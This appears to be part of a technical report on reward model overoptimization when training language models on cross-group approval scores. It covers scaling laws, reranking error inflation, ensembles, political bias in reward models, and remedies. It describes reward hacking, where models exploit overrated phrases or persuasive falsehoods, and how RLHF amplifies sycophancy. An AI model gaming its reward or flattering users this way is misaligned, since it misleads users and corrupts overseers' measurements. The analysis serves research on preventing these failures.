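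The project began with eight personas and dropped two because they hardly distinguished between answers. The religious persona rated about 95% of answers 1 or 2, and the secularist rated about 85% of them 4 or 5. If the developer had used the lowest persona rating as each answer's score, the religious persona would have determined nearly every score. Changing the model that played the personas affected the ratings more than rewriting the personas' instructions did.

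A follow-up survey, with 74 people and 656 ratings so far, found that people who shared a persona's values tended to rate answers in the same direction as the persona, but less extremely. willjgriff cautions that this check is unfinished, and only five participants matched the technology optimist persona, whose ratings barely correlated with theirs. Exaggerated personas are a particular problem for cross-group approval because they make the sides look further apart than they are, which could lead a developer to reject answers that real people on both sides would accept. A developer could run a larger test with PARETO's human ratings by giving simulated raters the same positions as the participants, showing them the same 1,600 answers and comparing the two sets of scores.

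## What happens when a predicted approval score is pushed hard

A reward model learns from answers that people have rated, and its predictions for new answers can be wrong. Reranking and training both favour answers with high predicted scores. Some of those answers score well because people would like them, and others because the reward model overrates them. The overrated answers become a bigger problem as a developer optimizes harder.

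Optimization can go wrong even when the predictions are right. People may approve of an answer as much as the reward model predicted, even though it is vague, false or flattering. New human ratings will show that a prediction was too high, but not that an answer people like is false, so the two problems need different remedies.

### How real quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores, and tracked how the gold score changed.

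They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reranking, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.4 with 16 candidate answers and 2.4 with 1,000. The gain in gold score closely followed two curves:

reranking: R(d) = d(α − β · d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β · log d)

The constant α reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the curve bends downward. The reranking curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would be 0.99 with 16 candidates, 1.25 at the peak with about 1,400, and 1.16 with 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

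Gao and colleagues chose the reranking curve using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. Larger reward models and more data both improved the gold score. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, so a small rater group may not provide enough data to fit a separate one.

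Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than reranking did for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The drift penalty described at the start of this report had the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

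Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Group-robust versions of DPO are therefore probably affected too.

### How much optimization the data can support

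Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(min(log M, K))

More optimization helps while K is below log M. Beyond that point, only more data helps, and it helps slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

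They tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, but plain log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log M fitted very slightly better. The exact shape of the relationship is therefore uncertain, but the gain clearly grows slowly with M, because formulas in which it rises with M or √M fitted much worse.

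If the same rule holds for each rater group, less optimization is safe for a group with a tenth as many comparisons as another. Its safe value of K is lower by between 1.2 and 2.3, under the upper and lower limits that Aouad and colleagues prove. For reranking, that means choosing from roughly a third to a tenth as many candidates. This is an extrapolation, because their experiments had no groups or human raters and did not train a language model on the scores.

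Reranking doesn't always overoptimize. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a reward model that scored at least one right answer to a test question above every wrong answer. With enough candidates, reranking would always choose a right answer to that question. Whether reranking overoptimizes depends on how the reward model scores the most overrated bad answers, and its average accuracy may be a poor guide to those scores.

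### Sixteen equally good answers

Reranking inflates a cross-group score. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers, and 60% of the people in each of two groups would approve of any given answer. A reward model predicts each group's approval with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. Because the true approval rates are identical, reranking selects the answer with the most favorable prediction errors.

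The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors for the two groups are independent, averaging them reduces the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.071, so the winner's predicted average is too high by 0.071 × 1.77, or about 0.125.

The calculation for the minimum rule uses the lower of the two errors, which averages −0.056. The highest of 16 such values averages 0.085, so the minimum rule overstates approval by less than the averaging rule does. If the two errors are always identical, combining the groups doesn't cancel any error, and both rules overstate approval by 0.10 × 1.77, or about 0.18.

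| Situation | Overstatement by the average | Overstatement by the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, independent errors | 0.000 | −0.056 |
| Best of 16, independent errors | 0.125 | 0.085 |
| Best of 16, identical errors | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Best of 1,000, independent errors | 0.229 | 0.197 |
| Best of 16, independent errors, true approval 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.176 |

The minimum looks safer in the second row only because it starts out as an underestimate. Choosing from 16 answers instead of taking one raises the predicted minimum by 0.141 and the predicted average by 0.125, so the minimum is slightly more sensitive to the search.

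The last row is more typical of a divisive question. When one group is clearly less satisfied, the minimum is almost always that group's prediction, and the other group's error no longer cancels any of the error in it. The minimum then overstates approval by more than the average does. If the reward model is less accurate for the less satisfied group, the overstatement is even larger.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for errors that are partly shared. If J predictions each have an error variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

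σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With two groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average overstates approval by about 0.15. For a wide class of errors, the overstatement is provably at most √(2v · log n), where v is the variance of the combined error and n is the number of candidates. For the 16 answers, this limit is 0.17 if the groups' errors are independent and 0.24 if they are identical.

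In this example the score is too high, but the developer loses nothing because every answer is equally good. In practice, some answers are better than others. If the groups' true approval varies between answers as much as the errors do, and just as independently, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has a predicted lead of 0.18 over the typical answer and a real lead of 0.09. Gao and colleagues show that with normally distributed noise of this kind, more optimization never makes the true result worse, so their falling curves must have another cause.

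One possible cause is a rare kind of answer whose approval the reward model greatly overestimates. Suppose one answer in 200 contains a phrase that gets a predicted approval of 0.99 in both groups, although only 30% of each group would approve. The chance that at least one candidate contains the phrase rises from about 8% with 16 candidates to over 99% with 1,000. Real approval of the highest-scoring answer falls from about 0.58 to 0.30, while its predicted score rises. Reinforcement learning might find the phrase sooner, because each reward for using it makes the language model more likely to use it again.

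### Errors in products and intercepts

When the score is the product of the groups' approvals, a given error in one group's predicted approval has the largest proportional effect if that group's approval is near zero. Answer P from the first example has approval of 0.9 in group A and 0.1 in group B. Overestimating group B's approval by 0.10 doubles the product from 0.09 to 0.18, while the same error for group A raises it only to 0.10. For answer Q, with approval of 0.6 in both groups, overestimating either one by 0.10 raises the product from 0.36 to 0.42.

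Doubling P's score doesn't bring it close to Q's, so reranking can tolerate this error. Training on the logarithm of the product is riskier, because raising a group's predicted approval from 0.02 to 0.06 earns the same reward as raising it from 0.3 to 0.9. The smaller rise is only four percentage points, which is well within the reward model's error. Adding a floor of 0.1 to every approval rate before taking the logarithm helps, because the small rise then earns less than a third as much reward as the large one.

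The intercept in the RLCF proposal averages out errors that differ between simulated raters but not, as noted earlier, errors that they share. Afrin and Shihab express this as an effective number of predictors:

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

By this formula, 100 simulated raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent raters. If raters on the same side all share the same error and the two sides' errors are independent, the intercept is no better than the average of two groups in the example above.

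These figures are calculations, and there is little evidence from people. The closest tests are the Supernotes study, where human ratings were lower than the predicted intercepts, and DeepMind's comparison of the average, the product and the minimum. Prediction error is only one possible explanation for either result. Neither study varied the number of candidates to find where real approval peaks. A brief search of research preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that did this for a cross-group score, though one may exist.

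### Why a group minimum is not an ensemble

A common defence against overoptimization is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models fitted to the same task. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fitted five reward models to identical data with different random seeds. They compared the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. A larger reward model again provided the gold score, and in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

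In reranking with up to 12,500 candidates, taking the lowest reward model score or penalizing disagreement between the models prevented any visible overoptimization, while taking the plain mean still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with single reward models on clean labels, and up to about 75% higher on noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small drift penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

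Cross-group approval takes a minimum, as one of the successful ensemble rules did, but it doesn't give the same protection against prediction errors. An ensemble's reward models all estimate the same quantity, so when four of them score an answer highly and the fifth does not, at least one is wrong, and using the lowest score is a sensible precaution. Reward models for different groups estimate different quantities. If one predicts 0.8 among liberals and another predicts 0.4 among conservatives, both may be right. The minimum then protects conservatives from being outvoted, but it doesn't guard against an error in the prediction of 0.4, because only one reward model made that prediction.

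Later evidence is less favourable to taking the lowest score, even for real ensembles. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found, using human preference data, that it worked less well than the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. They also found that reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to overrate the same answers. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better, but those runs are expensive.

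*UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a reward model that merges several specialised parts, reviews cheaper designs, such as ensembles whose members share most of one network and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. Sharing more of the network saves money, but given the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, it may also cause the members to share more errors. A developer who fits one reward model per rater group faces the same risk, because they will probably start all the models from the same base model.

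A developer could combine the two ideas by fitting several reward models to each group, subtracting a penalty for disagreement among that group's models, and then taking the minimum across groups. The score would be low for answers that a group probably dislikes or on which its opinion is unclear. But the group with the least data would have the largest penalty, so its score might be the minimum for many answers, even ones it liked. Collecting more ratings from that group would be the obvious remedy, but *Who Should We Listen to More?* warns that a developer who collects feedback to maximize average benefit can leave a group's needs unmet even when the budget is large enough to meet everyone's.

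Each reward model in an ensemble has an arbitrary zero point, as do Ben's scores and the cluster reward models in MaxMin-RLHF. Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small penalty during fitting that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This works for reward models that estimate the same thing, but for rater groups it would put the typical answer near zero in every group, even one that dislikes most of the answers, and so hide which group is least satisfied.

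### Political bias in reward models

Shared errors matter most for cross-group approval if they favour one side, and some evidence suggests that they do. *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* (MIT News, 2024) describes experiments by Suyash Fulay, Jad Kabbara and colleagues in which several open reward models trained on human preferences scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Even reward models trained only to distinguish true from false statements, with little or no political content in the training data, leaned the same way. The bias seemed to grow with model size. It was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

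The base model is one possible source. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, one reward model gave its top scores to versions of "Freedom" and another to versions of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, the difference persisted even after training on a surprising amount of preference data.

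An ensemble of models from different developers might not help much either, because the seven reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives* tended to favour the same demographic groups (an average rank correlation of 0.67, and 0.83 for political parties). People with more extreme political views tended to rank low. The study found no evidence that prompting could steer a reward model away from these biases, so asking a general reward model to judge "as a conservative" is probably a poor substitute for using conservative raters.

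None of these studies measured how accurately a reward model predicts a group's approval. They used reward models meant for everyone to score statements, single words and survey options. A hypothetical example shows what a similar bias would do to predicted group approval. Suppose a balanced answer has true approval of 0.60 among both liberals and conservatives, and a left-leaning answer has 0.68 among liberals and 0.55 among conservatives. The balanced answer has the higher true minimum. If the reward model's only error is to overestimate conservatives' approval of left-leaning wording by 0.10, the left-leaning answer's predicted minimum is 0.65, and it scores higher than the balanced one. A developer would then report more cross-group approval while giving conservatives answers they like less.

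All the reward models make this error, so comparing their scores can't reveal it. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can identify a shared error from the scores alone, since the scores would be the same if the answers really were that good. Detecting it requires an outside measurement. They add that errors in the outside measurement can't be distinguished from errors shared by all the reward models, and recommend two measurements whose errors are independent. For cross-group approval, those could be surveys of two separate samples from each group.

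### Answers that please both sides by saying little

Even a perfect prediction of approval can reward vagueness. Suppose a specific answer about rent control has approval of 0.80 on one side and 0.45 on the other, while a vague one has 0.55 on both. The vague answer scores higher on the minimum, but the specific one scores higher on the product (0.36 against 0.30) and the average. A developer who worries about vagueness therefore has some reason to prefer the product, although the minimum has advantages when groups differ in size.

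Li and colleagues expected RLCF to produce a bland style, which they call "optimally inoffensive". Ordinary reward models already push models towards uniform answers. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, assistants trained for helpfulness overused set formats, and summarizers wrote too much when trained for quality and too little when trained for factual consistency. Reward model ensembles did not prevent this because all their members shared the same preferences. Lambert adds that too much RLHF can make a model feel verbose or rigid even when no measurement shows a problem.

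Researchers have not tested whether cross-group approval makes blandness worse, since the Polis statements they checked for ambiguity came from people, not a trained model. The novelty bonus proposed for RLCF may not be enough to prevent blandness, because an unusual answer can still avoid the question. Asking raters separately whether the answer told them anything useful, and giving no reward to answers that fail, may work better. The consistency training described earlier treated unhelpful answers in much the same way.

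### Persuasive answers that are false

Li and colleagues use the term "helpfulness hacking" for cases where notes win high ratings because they are persuasive and seem neutral, even though they may be inaccurate. They worry that this will get worse as models get better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim. Having people give the final rating protects against notes that the reward model overrates, but much less against notes that also mislead the human raters.

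Opposing groups catch a false claim only if one of them objects to it (see the section on PARETO), and neither may object to an invented detail about how a vaccine is stored. Cross-group approval could even make such errors more convincing, because readers may take agreement across political lines as a sign of accuracy.

An answer would need to pass an accuracy check to earn any reward, rather than just get a bonus for being true. Suppose the reward is the lowest approval rate among the groups, plus 0.2 if the answer is true. A false answer whose lowest approval rate is 0.9 then beats a true one whose lowest rate is 0.6, since the true one scores only 0.8. If false answers earn nothing, approval can't make up for the error. But the checker will probably also be a language model, and training could produce answers with false claims that it accepts.

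Li and colleagues suggest helping raters directly by having one AI system attack a note, looking for misused sources and evidence against it, while another defends it. The rater would then judge the exchange. Li and colleagues did not test this method, which would also take more of the raters' time. They already fear that large numbers of machine-written notes could overload raters.

### Flattery

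Flattery, or sycophancy, is the tendency to agree with what a user seems to believe even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimization increases it. If raters favour agreement, the reward model learns to favour it too, and flattering answers become overrepresented among high-scoring answers. Stronger optimization then selects more of them. For example, if the flattering answers are exactly the highest-scoring tenth, a single sampled answer has a 10% chance of being flattering, but the highest-scoring of 16 has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

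Shapira and colleagues show that strong optimization can increase flattery even if flattering answers score lower on average, as long as a few of them score extremely high. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep flattery from rising above its level in the starting model. Among trained models that meet this condition, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. But their experiments used ordinary rewards, with no rater groups.

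Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that methods for representing many views overlook this problem. If a model agreed with every conservative user and every liberal user, its answers as a whole would cover both positions, but no user would encounter disagreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to keep disagreement visible and to change position only for a reason, not because the user insists. Their small test of two models supports the concern but did not involve cross-group approval.

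A cross-group score could reduce political flattery if both sides rate the same answer, as in PARETO. If a user calls gun control tyranny and the model agrees, raters who support gun control will probably object, so the minimum score across groups will be low.

The protection disappears if a developer relies on feedback from the users who asked the questions. Conservatives and liberals would then each rate mostly answers to their own group's questions. A model that agreed with everyone could have high approval in both groups, so the minimum of their averages would also be high. Raters who see only the final answer in a long conversation may also miss that the model changed its position under pressure. And neither group has much reason to object to flattery without political content, such as praise for a poor business plan, so a developer would still need an agreement penalty for that.

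### Collecting new ratings during training

The most direct defence against wrong predictions is to keep collecting human ratings. A developer can pause training, have members of each group rate the language model's latest answers, and refit the reward model before continuing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that repeated retraining on fresh human feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less. This finding is about ordinary reward models, not ones that predict approval across groups.

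For cross-group approval, the new ratings should come from every group and cover both high-scoring answers and a random selection. Overestimates accumulate among the high-scoring answers, while the random ones show whether real approval has risen since the last round. If the last round of training raised predicted approval in the least approving group from 0.60 to 0.75 but measured approval stayed at 0.60, the developer should return to the earlier model or collect more data from that group before going further.
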